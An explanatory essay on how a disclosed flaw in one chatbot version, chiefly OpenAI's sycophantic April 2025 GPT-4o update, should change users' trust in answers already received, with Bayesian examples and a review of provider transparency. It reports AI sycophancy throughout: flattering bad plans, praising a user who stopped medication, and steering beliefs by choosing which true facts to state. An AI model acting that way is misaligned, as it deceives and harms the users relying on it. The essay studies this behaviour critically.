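# How public knowledge of a model version's flaws changes user trust in its past answers

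## Model versions, disclosed flaws and trust in old answers

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that its maker trains to produce text. After release, companies often replace the model with a changed version under the same product name. Sometimes a company later says publicly that a change was a mistake. By then, people have already pasted the model's answers into documents, followed the advice in them, or used them to make up their minds about something.

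Researchers have barely studied how such an announcement affects people's confidence in answers they already have, as opposed to their trust in AI generally. No published study appears to have measured this after a company disclosed a flaw in one particular version. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers debrief participants after the task, telling them that the AI they used was biased or deceptive. Those experiments measure several different things as "trust", and an effect on one may not carry over to another.

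In a well-documented case from April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

### Versions, snapshots and aliases

A model version is a particular state of a model as users receive it. A company can produce a new version by training the model further or by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. A snapshot is a version, usually with a date in its name, that the company does not alter after release. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told developers in 2025 that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform and do not change. An alias is a stable name that can point to different snapshots over time. Anthropic's "-latest" aliases automatically pointed to the newest snapshot. According to a July 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers, the alias `gpt-5.6`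 sends requests to the model `gpt-5.6-sol`.

A model name's format doesn't show whether it is a fixed snapshot or an alias that can move to a newer model. Anthropic says that a dateless name such as `claude-sonnet-4-6` is also a fixed snapshot, and that the belief that it rolls forward to newer models is a common misconception. Knowing where an alias points today also doesn't establish where it pointed when someone received an answer. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer asked when `gpt-4o` had started to point to `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. The reply listed the then-current pairings.

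People who use ChatGPT through its app or website rarely see any of these names. For them, "GPT-4o" worked like an alias, because OpenAI put out five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness under that one label in the year after its launch in May 2024. Their only official record of what changed was OpenAI's changelog, a public, dated list of changes to a product, also known as release notes. Changelogs vary in what they cover. *Silent Updates* (2026) scores AI providers on how they disclose changes to models already in use, with separate items for whether a changelog exists and whether it describes changes in behaviour as well as new releases. OpenAI's changelog gave little detail about behaviour. In an August 2024 entry in its *Model Release Notes*, the company acknowledged that it would like to tell users exactly how the responses differ, but that working out how to measure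 and communicate this is "an ongoing area of research in itself".

### The update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. That Friday's three-sentence changelog entry mentions changes to when the model saves memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), Altman also admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering, and promised a fix.

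Users noticed over the weekend and posted screenshots. VentureBeat (2025) reported that one user had described a gag business selling excrement on a stick, and ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. In a more serious case, ChatGPT said it was proud of a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The screenshots are good evidence that this version could respond this way. They don't reliably indicate how often it did, because some of the people posting were joking or testing the model on purpose.

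On Sunday 27 April Altman acknowledged the problem in a post, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to dampen the behaviour. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported the wording that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted: the earlier prompt included the instruction "try to match the user's vibe", and the revised one included "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The changelog has no entry for the Sunday patch. On Monday 28 April OpenAI started rolling users back to an earlier version. This took about 24 hours, and free users got the earlier version before paying users did. Within six days, one person could have received answers from the March version of GPT-4o, the April update, the April update under new instructions, and the March version again, all under the same label.

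OpenAI published its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. In it, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. The developer Simon Willison (2025) called the statement "relatively thin". Three days later, OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison (2025) likened to a good postmortem after a service outage. In this account, OpenAI said the update had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

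In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem to the last stage of training. In that stage, the model writes responses to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which can favour an agreeable answer over a correct one. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

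The tests before launch had much the same blind spot. Results on fixed sets of test questions looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version and the company compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because users had reacted well. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that staff called the update HH and that users in the trial preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected and, according to three employees, set up a chat channel to discuss the update's sycophancy. This is hard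 to reconcile with OpenAI's own account, in which nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

Whichever account is right, the people who tried this version liked it. Its defect was that its answers were pleasing, so a user who remembers an answer from that weekend as helpful still knows very little about whether it was good.

OpenAI also admitted that it had communicated the update poorly. It had expected a fairly subtle change and so "didn't proactively announce it", and its release notes had not contained enough information. It promised to announce future updates, subtle or not, and to explain their known limitations. A changelog entry and a post from the chief executive had mentioned the update, so the main failure was that neither warned users to expect answers that leaned towards agreement.

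Neither statement includes advice about answers already given, such as a suggestion to re-read, re-ask or double-check what ChatGPT told users between 24 and 29 April. The first points users to custom instructions, which shape later replies, and the second sets out six changes to OpenAI's process, all for future launches. Yet the second statement also lists, among OpenAI's biggest lessons, how many people had come to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". That July, four former technology officials of US government agencies raised the gap in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which includes as an open question how OpenAI informed users, after the rollback, about the kind of responses they had received.

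### The version that came back

Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* quotes Altman's post of 27 April, which said that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew only one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, which staff called GG, dated from late March and was itself one of the updates Altman meant. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback still implied that the restored version was sound, and OpenAI encouraged that reading when it wrote that people were now using a version with "more balanced behavior".

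That March update also came with little explanation. Willison complained at the time, in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, that the release notes amounted to a single tweet. OpenAI's changelog does have a longer entry for 27 March, which describes the model as "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative" and contains no warning about flattery.

Direct evidence on how the restored version behaved is patchy. A reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT after the rollback whether she was a god, and it replied that no evidence supports the idea that any human is literally a deity. This is somewhat reassuring, but a single extreme question does not show how the same model would judge a mediocre business plan. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical report on GPT-4o's successor published in August 2025, has better figures. In it, OpenAI disclosed that it had also adjusted the system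 prompt of the GPT-4o version left in production, and noted that such edits have a more limited effect than changes in training. On OpenAI's test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the successor's main model scored 0.052. In early trials with real users, sycophantic responses were less common with the new model, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

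OpenAI gave no score for the withdrawn update, so we cannot use these numbers to work out how much sycophancy the rollback removed. They do show that the GPT-4o in service that summer was still quite sycophantic. Some version of GPT-4o stayed available in ChatGPT until February 2026.

The period OpenAI disclosed therefore probably did not match the period of the flaw. A user who knew only the first statement would doubt a few days of answers in late April but not the answers from the four weeks before, which came from a version that the chief executive had implied was also too sycophantic.

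### Three ways to respond

Goldman quotes Willison on the risk that people might "make meaningful life decisions" on advice meant to make them feel good. Suppose that on Saturday 26 April, Ana asks ChatGPT about a plan to put $30,000 of savings into a coffee cart. The reply praises the plan, states that carts like this usually earn back their cost within a year, and urges Ana to start before the summer. Ana pays a deposit on Sunday, then reads on Wednesday that OpenAI has withdrawn the version that wrote the reply.

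Four things could now change, and they are easy to confuse. Trust is Ana's expectation that ChatGPT's answers are good, which researchers usually measure by asking for a rating on a scale. Reliance is acting on an answer, whatever the user says about trusting it. Ana relied on the reply by paying the deposit, and might say in a survey on Thursday that ChatGPT is untrustworthy but still pay the balance on Friday. Belief in a claim is whether Ana still thinks that coffee carts pay for themselves in a year. The rating of the answer is how accurate or helpful Ana judges the whole reply to have been. Ana could mark the reply down as flattery but keep the one-year figure in the budget, so a researcher who recorded only the rating would wrongly conclude that Ana had stopped believing the figure.

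Retroactive recalibration means changing one's confidence in answers already received. Ana would go back to Saturday's reply, treat the one-year figure as unproven, and ask somebody who runs a cart for real numbers before paying the rest. Asking ChatGPT again would be a weaker check than it seems, because the new answer would come from the March version. How much she should lower her confidence is a separate question, and the answer may well differ for the praise and the figure.

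With prospective recalibration, a person changes their confidence only in future answers. Ana concludes that ChatGPT flatters people, and from then on asks it to list the reasons why a plan could fail. But Ana doesn't re-examine Saturday's verdict, and the $30,000 still depends on it. To an observer, Ana would seem to have learned the lesson, because Ana's trust rating has dropped and the new questions are better.

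Ana might also keep believing the old answer. The most likely reason is perhaps that Ana never saw the news. Another possible reason is that Altman called the update "annoying", which sounds like a complaint about tone, so a reader could reasonably assume the facts in the replies were unaffected. Ana might also think the model only flattered people with silly ideas. Or Ana might have checked the one-year figure with a cart owner before paying the deposit, in which case keeping the belief is sensible. A count of how many people changed their minds would not distinguish between these reasons.

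## How much an old answer should be doubted once the flaw is known

The news Ana received on Wednesday was about ChatGPT and contained nothing about coffee carts. Philosophers call this kind of news an undercutting defeater because it removes a reason for believing something without showing that the thing is false. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, John Pollock gives the example of Herbert, an ornithologist who says that not all swans are white. If someone reliable then says that Herbert is incompetent, the listener should stop relying on Herbert's word. But Herbert might have been right by accident, so the listener still has no reason to think that all swans are white. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion itself is false, such as seeing a black swan when you believe that all swans are white.

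Praise from a model version is weaker evidence once the version is known to be sycophantic. Ana should stop counting the reply in the cart's favour, and her confidence should fall back towards where it stood before she asked. She would be wrong, though, to conclude from the sycophancy that the cart is a bad idea. For that she would need evidence against the cart itself, such as a local owner's accounts showing two years of losses.

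The reply may also have affected Ana's own reasoning. Suppose she found its arguments convincing and now believes in the cart because of them, no longer because of ChatGPT's word. The disclosure then gives her a reason to doubt her own assessment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot, Aisha, who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then realizes that she is flying high enough to risk oxygen shortage, which impairs reasoning without the pilot noticing, and that pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Many philosophers think Aisha should become less confident that she has enough fuel, even though her gauge readings haven't changed.

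Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that accepting this kind of defeat leads to a puzzle. If the gauges support Aisha's conclusion, a rule to believe what the evidence supports still applies to her. An exception for suspected impairment would also be open to doubt, as would any rule about when to apply it. Some philosophers therefore hold that Aisha should stay confident about the fuel while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't support that confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Sophie Horowitz with the reply that Aisha could then do this on flight after flight, count every conclusion as correct, and "prove" from her perfect record that the altitude never affected her.

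That reply seems right, at least for Ana's case. She can't tell by introspection whether Saturday's reply persuaded her because its arguments were good or because it left out the bad news, so re-reading it and finding it convincing again doesn't verify it.

### What an approval is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction. For a plan that a chatbot has approved, the rule is:

P(sound | approval) = P(sound) × P(approval | sound) ÷ P(approval)

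The last term covers approvals of sound and unsound plans alike, so a chatbot that approves of nearly everything gives approvals that mean little.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, extended this to a source whose reliability is uncertain. In their model an instrument is either fully reliable or a randomiser, which gives a positive report with some fixed probability whatever the truth is. If h is the prior chance that the claim is true, r the chance that the instrument is reliable, and a the randomiser's rate of positive reports, then a positive report directly about the claim raises its chance of being true to h(r + a(1 − r)) ÷ (hr + a(1 − r)). With h at 30% and both r and a at 50%, the result is 56%, compared with 100% if the instrument were known to be reliable.

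A sycophantic model is biased in one direction, so it isn't a randomiser. Osimani and Landes describe a closer match in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, where the reliable source makes some random errors and the biased source favours positive reports but sometimes gives negative ones.

The numbers in this example are invented, since OpenAI published no approval rates for the April update. Suppose that 30% of plans like Ana's are sound, and that the normal version approves 90% of sound plans and 20% of unsound ones. Out of 1,000 plans, it approves 270 sound ones and 140 unsound ones, so its approval raises the chance that a plan is sound from 30% to 66%. The flawed version approves 98% of sound plans and 80% of unsound ones. That is 294 sound plans and 560 unsound ones, so its approval raises the chance only to 34%.

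The figure for Ana is 34% because she asked on Saturday, after the rollout had finished. Someone who asked on Thursday, partway through the rollout, might think either version equally likely to have answered. For that person, the figure after an approval is 45%, and the probability that the flawed version wrote the reply rises to 68%, because that version approves much more often. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people do reason from a message to its source, rating a source as less reliable after it made an unexpected claim.

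Unlike its approval, the flattering version's rejection of a plan is slightly stronger evidence than the normal version's, because it so rarely rejects a sound plan. A rejection lowers the chance that the plan is sound from 30% to 5% if it comes from the normal version, and to 4% if it comes from the flattering one. Young and de-Wit (2025) reach the same conclusion about politics in *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, where their model predicts that sources persuade more when they speak against their own side. So a user who throws out every answer from the flawed period also makes a mistake, because those answers include some of the best warnings the model gave.

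However, a sycophantic model tends to agree with whatever the user seems to think, and OpenAI said that the update had also validated users' doubts. If Ana had opened with "I suspect this is a stupid idea", the model could have rejected it just to agree with her. She should discount agreement with the view she expressed, whether hopeful or gloomy.

The user's other answers from the same days help show which version wrote the answer in doubt. Suppose the person who asked on Thursday also got approval for two unrelated plans in the same session. The chance that the same flawed version wrote all three replies then rises to 90%, and the chance that the first plan is sound drops from 45% to 38%. Bovens and Hartmann found the same odd effect in their model. A second positive report from one instrument, about a different prediction of the same hypothesis, can lower confidence in the hypothesis,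 because the instrument starts to look like one that always gives positive reports.

They also describe a remedy, calibration. An archaeologist who doubts a dating technique can try it on artefacts with their dates carved into them, and a user can look through the old conversations for a question whose answer they now know. If the version that approved the plan on Thursday had also rejected an idea the user knew to be hopeless, the chance that it was the flawed version would be 20% before counting the approval, and the plan's chance would be 55% instead of 45%. This only works for people who have found out the truth about something the model told them. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) builds the same limit into a simulation. Its simulated users can accept the AI's answer, verify it or solve the task alone, and only verifying shows them the truth about the AI.

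### When a second look pays

Lower confidence doesn't by itself make an answer worth re-checking. Let s be the chance that the plan is sound, G the gain if a sound plan goes ahead, L the loss if an unsound one does, and C the cost of a check that always shows correctly whether the plan is sound. Going ahead without checking brings sG − (1 − s)L on average. Checking first, and going ahead only if the plan passes, brings sG − C on average, while dropping the plan brings 0.

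Checking is therefore better than going ahead when the chance of error times the loss averted, (1 − s)L, is greater than the cost of the check, C. With a loss of 1,000 and a cost of 500, the user should check once the chance of error passes 50%. The table also includes a gain of 2,000 for a sound plan and shows the average result of each choice after an approval.

| Which version answered | Chance the plan is sound | Go ahead unchecked | Check first | Drop the plan |
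|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 66% | 976 | 817 | 0 |
| Either, equally likely | 45% | 339 | 392 | 0 |
| Flawed | 34% | 33 | 189 | 0 |

Before the flaw is disclosed, a user who assumes the normal version answered does better using the answer without checking it. After the disclosure, the same user should check it, even if unsure which version answered.

The disclosure changes whether the user should check an approval only if a check costs between 34% and 66% of the possible loss. If it costs less, the user should have checked even the normal version's approval, and if it costs more, the user shouldn't check even the flawed version's. Ana stood to lose up to $30,000 and could have phoned a cart owner for almost nothing, so she should have called before paying the deposit, whatever she believed about ChatGPT. By Wednesday, only the money she can still keep counts as "loss averted", so if she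 can't recover the deposit, she should weigh the cost of checking against the balance alone.

Checking the plan is better than dropping it only when sG is greater than C. If a sound plan would bring in only 1,000, the disclosure changes the best choice from going ahead to dropping the plan, because at 45% both going ahead and checking lose money on average. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) derives a matching condition for AI agents deciding whether to verify a stored premise before acting on it. When an agent would otherwise do nothing, verifying is worthwhile only if it costs less than the chance that the premise is true times the loss from doing nothing.

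Real checks are also imperfect. In the 45% case, a perfect check is worth up to 554, but one that is right four times out of five is worth only about 265, less than its cost of 500. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) presents AI models with 74 scenarios in which they decide whether to test a collaborator before relying on it. In 32 of them, the best choice is not to test. In one of those, a test costs 0.30 and reduces the expected loss by 0.046, yet six of the seven models ran it. The scenarios are artificial, so the proportion doesn't carry over to ordinary users, but a notice telling everyone to re-check everything would waste a lot of effort.

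People may also check the wrong answers, since it is natural to look twice at a surprising answer and accept an agreeable one. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show mathematically that this habit can encourage sycophancy. They assume that a company wants its model to look as reliable as advertised and gains nothing from agreement itself. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does best by making some answers lean towards what users already believe. After a disclosure of sycophancy, the past answers that most need rechecking are therefore the ones that users found least surprising.

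### Confirmed answers and later beliefs

In Pollock's system a conclusion stands as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it. If Ana had asked a cart owner before paying and got the same answer, the owner's word would still support her conclusion after the disclosure removed ChatGPT's support.

Suppose the owner judges plans exactly as well as the normal version of ChatGPT does. If both approve a plan, there is a 90% chance that it is sound. If ChatGPT's approval could have come from either version, the chance is 78%. The expected loss from going ahead is then about 216, well below the cost of another check, so Ana could reasonably read the news and do nothing.

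This holds only if the confirmation is independent. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* defines independent sources as ones whose reports depend on the facts and not on what other sources say. A friend who was persuaded by ChatGPT's reply isn't independent, and neither is a second answer from the same version. Even if the version's errors varied at random between replies, a second approval would raise the 45% to only 53%, because both replies would come from the same flawed version. In practice the errors probably repeat, so the second approval adds less.

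Beliefs that grew out of the old answer need correction too. Koons (2021) explains in *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning* that, in Pollock's system, a conclusion is defeated if a step it directly rests on is defeated outright. The effect is usually milder with probabilities. Suppose a user took the approval as a reason to expect to leave their job by next summer, which is 90% likely if the plan is sound and 20% likely if it isn't. When the chance that the plan is sound falls from 66% to 45%, the chance of leaving the job falls from 66% to 51%. The correction is smaller when the expectation also depends on other considerations, but it doesn't disappear. To make it, the user has to remember that the expectation began with ChatGPT.

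A user who has forgotten which beliefs came from the model can't tell which ones to revise. Philosophers also disagree about whether an undercutting defeater works only on someone who has a view about where the belief came from. *Dualism about undercutting defeat* (2024) argues that this depends on what the defeater targets.

### When every fact in the answer is true

The example treats an answer as either right or wrong. A sycophantic answer can also mislead through true statements, which an ordinary fact-check would miss.

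Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a person who forms a hypothesis from some data and tells a chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot replies with examples drawn from the world as it is, and as these accumulate, the person's beliefs move towards the truth. A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from the world as it would be if the hypothesis were true. The person doesn't know this and updates by Bayes' rule as usual.

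Batista and Griffiths then average over all the hypotheses that people might have stated and all the examples they might have received. The biased sampling cancels the updating, so the average probability of each hypothesis is the same after the exchange as before, and people as a group have learned nothing. Yet each individual grows steadily more certain of whichever hypothesis they mentioned. If a flawed version worked purely in this way, users who learned of it should return to the confidence they had before they asked. In the coffee-cart example, they would end up slightly higher, at 34% instead of 30%, because the flawed version still rejects one unsound plan in five.

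To test the model, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online for a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three must be even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct, and received another sequence from a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The chatbot's instructions differed between five groups of participants.

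| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Gave sequences that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% | not compared here |
| Gave sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Had no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

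The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm users' guesses. People who received random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot, a clear difference. The rule was found by 8.4% of people whose sequences fitted their guess and 14.1% of those whose sequences broke it, but that difference could be chance. Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1% of the random group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose sequences fitted their guess. The puzzle was abstract and the stakes were low. The study measured people's belief in a guess, and whether the guess was correct, during the conversation. It did not test what people believe after learning that the chatbot was biased.

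The confirming chatbot misled people even though every sequence it gave satisfied the real rule. Someone who checked each one afterward would have found no errors and would still have been just as wrong about the rule. So besides confirming the facts in Saturday's reply, Ana needs to look for what it left out, such as how many carts close in their first year.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated 100-round conversations and also found that a chatbot could drive some ideally rational users to 99% confidence in a falsehood just by choosing which true facts to state. Users who knew from the start that the chatbot might be sycophantic reached such false confidence much less often, though at many levels of sycophancy still more often than with an impartial chatbot. For these users, a sycophantic chatbot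 limited to true facts was more dangerous than one that made things up, apparently because selective truth is harder to detect. So even a perfectly rational user can be misled after a general warning that a version flattered people.

An experiment on real choices suggests the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions in ten of thirty tasks, such as investing money or sharing it, with or without a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after chatting. A more sycophantic chatbot reduced this effect but didn't push people further apart than they were with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it, so only sycophancy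 beyond what they are used to distorts their choices.

If so, how much more a user should doubt an old answer depends on how much they had already discounted it. The 66% in the example applies to someone who knew that the normal version approves one unsound plan in five, and so needs to correct only for the extra approvals. Someone who had taken every approval at face value should lower their confidence more, and someone who had given ChatGPT's praise no weight doesn't need to lower it at all.

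### Does the admission count in the maker's favour?

A disclosure is also evidence about the company. A company that finds and admits its own mistakes may deserve more trust than one that stays quiet. If so, a disclosure should make users less suspicious.

Disclosing a flaw can be a reason to trust a company's other versions more, but not the flawed version's past answers. Suppose careful companies ship a flawed version 10% of the time and disclose 80% of their flaws, while careless ones ship a flawed version 30% of the time and disclose 20%. Careful companies then disclose a flaw in 8% of their versions, and careless ones in 6%. A user who had thought the two kinds equally likely should, after a disclosure, think it 57% likely that the company is careful. The chance of a hidden flaw in another version, about which the company has said nothing, falls from 14% to 12%. Ana's 34% stays the same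 because it depends on how often the flawed version approved unsound plans, which the later disclosure doesn't affect.

The credit for disclosing a flaw also depends on why the company disclosed it. If public pressure forces careless companies to disclose 80% of their flaws as well, an announcement becomes three times as likely to come from a careless company as from a careful one. Wanting to look reliable doesn't guarantee candour either. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, a company that wants to look reliable never does best by having its AI model report truthfully, although their result covers an AI model's answers and not a company's announcements. In April 2025, OpenAI published its first statement after users had spent a weekend posting screenshots, so the admission was weaker evidence of candour than an unprompted one would have been.

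## Whether users hear of a flaw and can tell which answers it touched

Ana could work out which version wrote Saturday's reply only because OpenAI published the rollout dates and she asked after the rollout ended and before the rollback began. Most people with an old answer are in a worse position. To tell whether a flaw affected it, they need to know that the flaw existed, when it was present, and how it changed answers, and they need a record of which version answered them.

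### Changes that nobody announces

Some changes to chatbots never become news, and in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) found three in one month that left little or no trace in the chat products. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev put the same questions twice a day to five chatbot set-ups from Mistral, Google and Anthropic, through the interfaces ordinary users see. Vasilyev asked each set-up to score the long-term effects of 40 actions of recent US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms, rate its confidence and give a short reason.

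Mistral's chatbot changed on 27 September, when the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new chat product. Its comments became three to four times longer, its confidence fell by about one point on a five-point scale, and its scores became milder. The main sign on the screen was a renamed option. Mistral mentioned in its release notes that it was moving accounts in phases from 14 September, but users couldn't tell from that date when their own accounts moved.

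Vasilyev asked Claude Sonnet 5 every day for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. It usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August 2026. On those days its comments were also 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested. Vasilyev infers that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. The usual behaviour returned for one day in the middle of this period, and on 28 September Sonnet gave both cutoff dates at different times of day. Users couldn't have matched an answer from that day to a version by its date alone.

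Claude Opus 5 responded much more neutrally on five of the seven days before Anthropic released its successor. At its highest effort setting, the share of presidential actions it scored as having no material effect rose to 14%, from 2.5% or less on other days. Its stated cutoff and the length of its comments did not change, so neither gave a clue that its answers had shifted. Vasilyev could not find the cause.

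These changes were not necessarily flaws, since nobody knows the correct score for a presidential action. Vasilyev also chose the five unusual Opus days after looking at the data, which makes a difference look larger than it is. A comparison of all the days before the successor's release with all the days after it avoids that problem, and it still showed a significant difference on 11 of 12 measures. Even so, across all the chatbots and days, 95% of the scores for an action had the same sign as the median score. So a user who could prove that the version had changed would still have only a weak reason to expect a different verdict on any one question.

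A larger shift took place in xAI's Grok 4. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far the model endorsed a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, the web version's scores ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. Two weeks later, they all lay between 70 and 75. Over the same fortnight, the average score through the API, which developers use to connect their own software to the model, stayed at about 25, so a tester who checked only the API would have missed the change. xAI published no official account of it, although the company's owner, Elon Musk, reposted a message that cited company insiders on an update to the system prompt.

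According to *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), xAI keeps a public repository of successive versions of Grok's system prompts, and Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude chat products. These records help only when the prompt has changed. Anthropic's page for Opus 5 shows a single prompt, dated 24 July, which covers all of Vasilyev's month.

Sometimes the company's leadership doesn't know about a change either. Grok ran with altered system prompts on the social network X in three incidents in 2025. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

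Even when a company announces a flaw, the users who received the affected answers may not hear of it. No published survey appears to show how many users read release notes or system cards (the technical reports that companies publish with new models), or how many know which model they are using. The share of users who could connect a disclosure to their own answers is therefore unknown. It is probably small, since they would have to follow technical notices and remember when they got their answers.

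### What providers publish

*Silent Updates* gives the most systematic picture of what a diligent reader could find. Sophia Abraham of Pivotal Research and Ben Bucknall of the University of Oxford examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API and seven hosts, such as Amazon and Together AI, that run models on their servers for other businesses. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions for the providers, on topics like version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and safety tests. It has four separate questions for the hosts.

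The providers averaged 16.4 points, or 44% of the maximum of 37. OpenAI got the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere got 22 but has a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI, because it has no comparable chatbot and so was exempt from two questions. The separate counts are more useful than the total, which combines items that differ greatly in importance to someone with an old answer. For example, providers earn points for giving months of notice before they retire a model, but that notice doesn't help anyone identify a version.

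| What the Scorecard looked for | How many had it |
|---|---|
| Model names in the API that carry a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Documentation of a name that stays fixed to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A public list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
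| A way for outsiders to tie a served answer to an evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| A chatbot that discloses the snapshot behind it | 0 of 7 |

Changelogs cover launches and prices much better than changes in the behaviour of existing models. DeepSeek is a partial exception, because its release notes record changes to the model behind the name `deepseek-chat`. That name covered ten documented releases in 19 months, so a developer who logged only the name would need the exact date of each answer to find which version produced it.

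No provider lets outsiders confirm that the model behind an answer is the one the company tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes models called gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, while developers can call a snapshot named `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. OpenAI hasn't published which snapshot produced the card's figures, so the sycophancy score of 0.052 for gpt-5-main may not describe the version that wrote a given answer. Anthropic came closest by stating that it had evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of the figures are the highest results from several internal snapshots, and outsiders must trust Anthropic that the model it serves is the one it tested.

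Test results for one version of a model don't carry over well to the next. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three successive generations of four openly available model families on questions about truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores changed by an average of eight percentage points from one generation to the next, and 47.5% of the changes were declines. The Qwen family's score on a truthfulness test fell from 51% to 25%. The models were small and most of the tests were adapted versions, so the numbers don't apply to ChatGPT or Claude. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a newer version of a model can reliably judge an older version's answers.

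The Scorecard has several limits. One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how far two raters would have disagreed. The paper gives the number of providers that document changes in a version's behaviour as four in one place and three in another. For part of the study, Meta's API was available only as a preview or through a waiting list. The Scorecard measures what companies publish, so a low score is no evidence that a company changes its models more often than others.

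Two of the hosts show that better records are possible. Replicate labels each deployed model with a hash, a code computed from the model's contents, so any change to the model changes the code. A developer who saved the hash with an answer could later confirm which model had written it. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which can affect the output. The other six hosts do not disclose this.

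### What a saved chat shows

A person who opens an old conversation in a chat app can usually see only the text and, at best, a model family name such as "GPT-5" or "Claude Sonnet". None of the companies behind the seven chatbots in the Scorecard disclosed which dated snapshot their chatbot was using at any given time. Only Mistral listed changes to its chatbot in its developer changelog.

Even the family name can cover several models. Many products use routing, in which software chooses the model or server that handles each message. The provider can also substitute one model for another partway through a conversation. Two replies in the same saved chat may therefore have come from different models, with nothing in the text to show where the model changed. Abraham and Bucknall could not measure routing because none of the nine providers includes the chosen route in its API responses.

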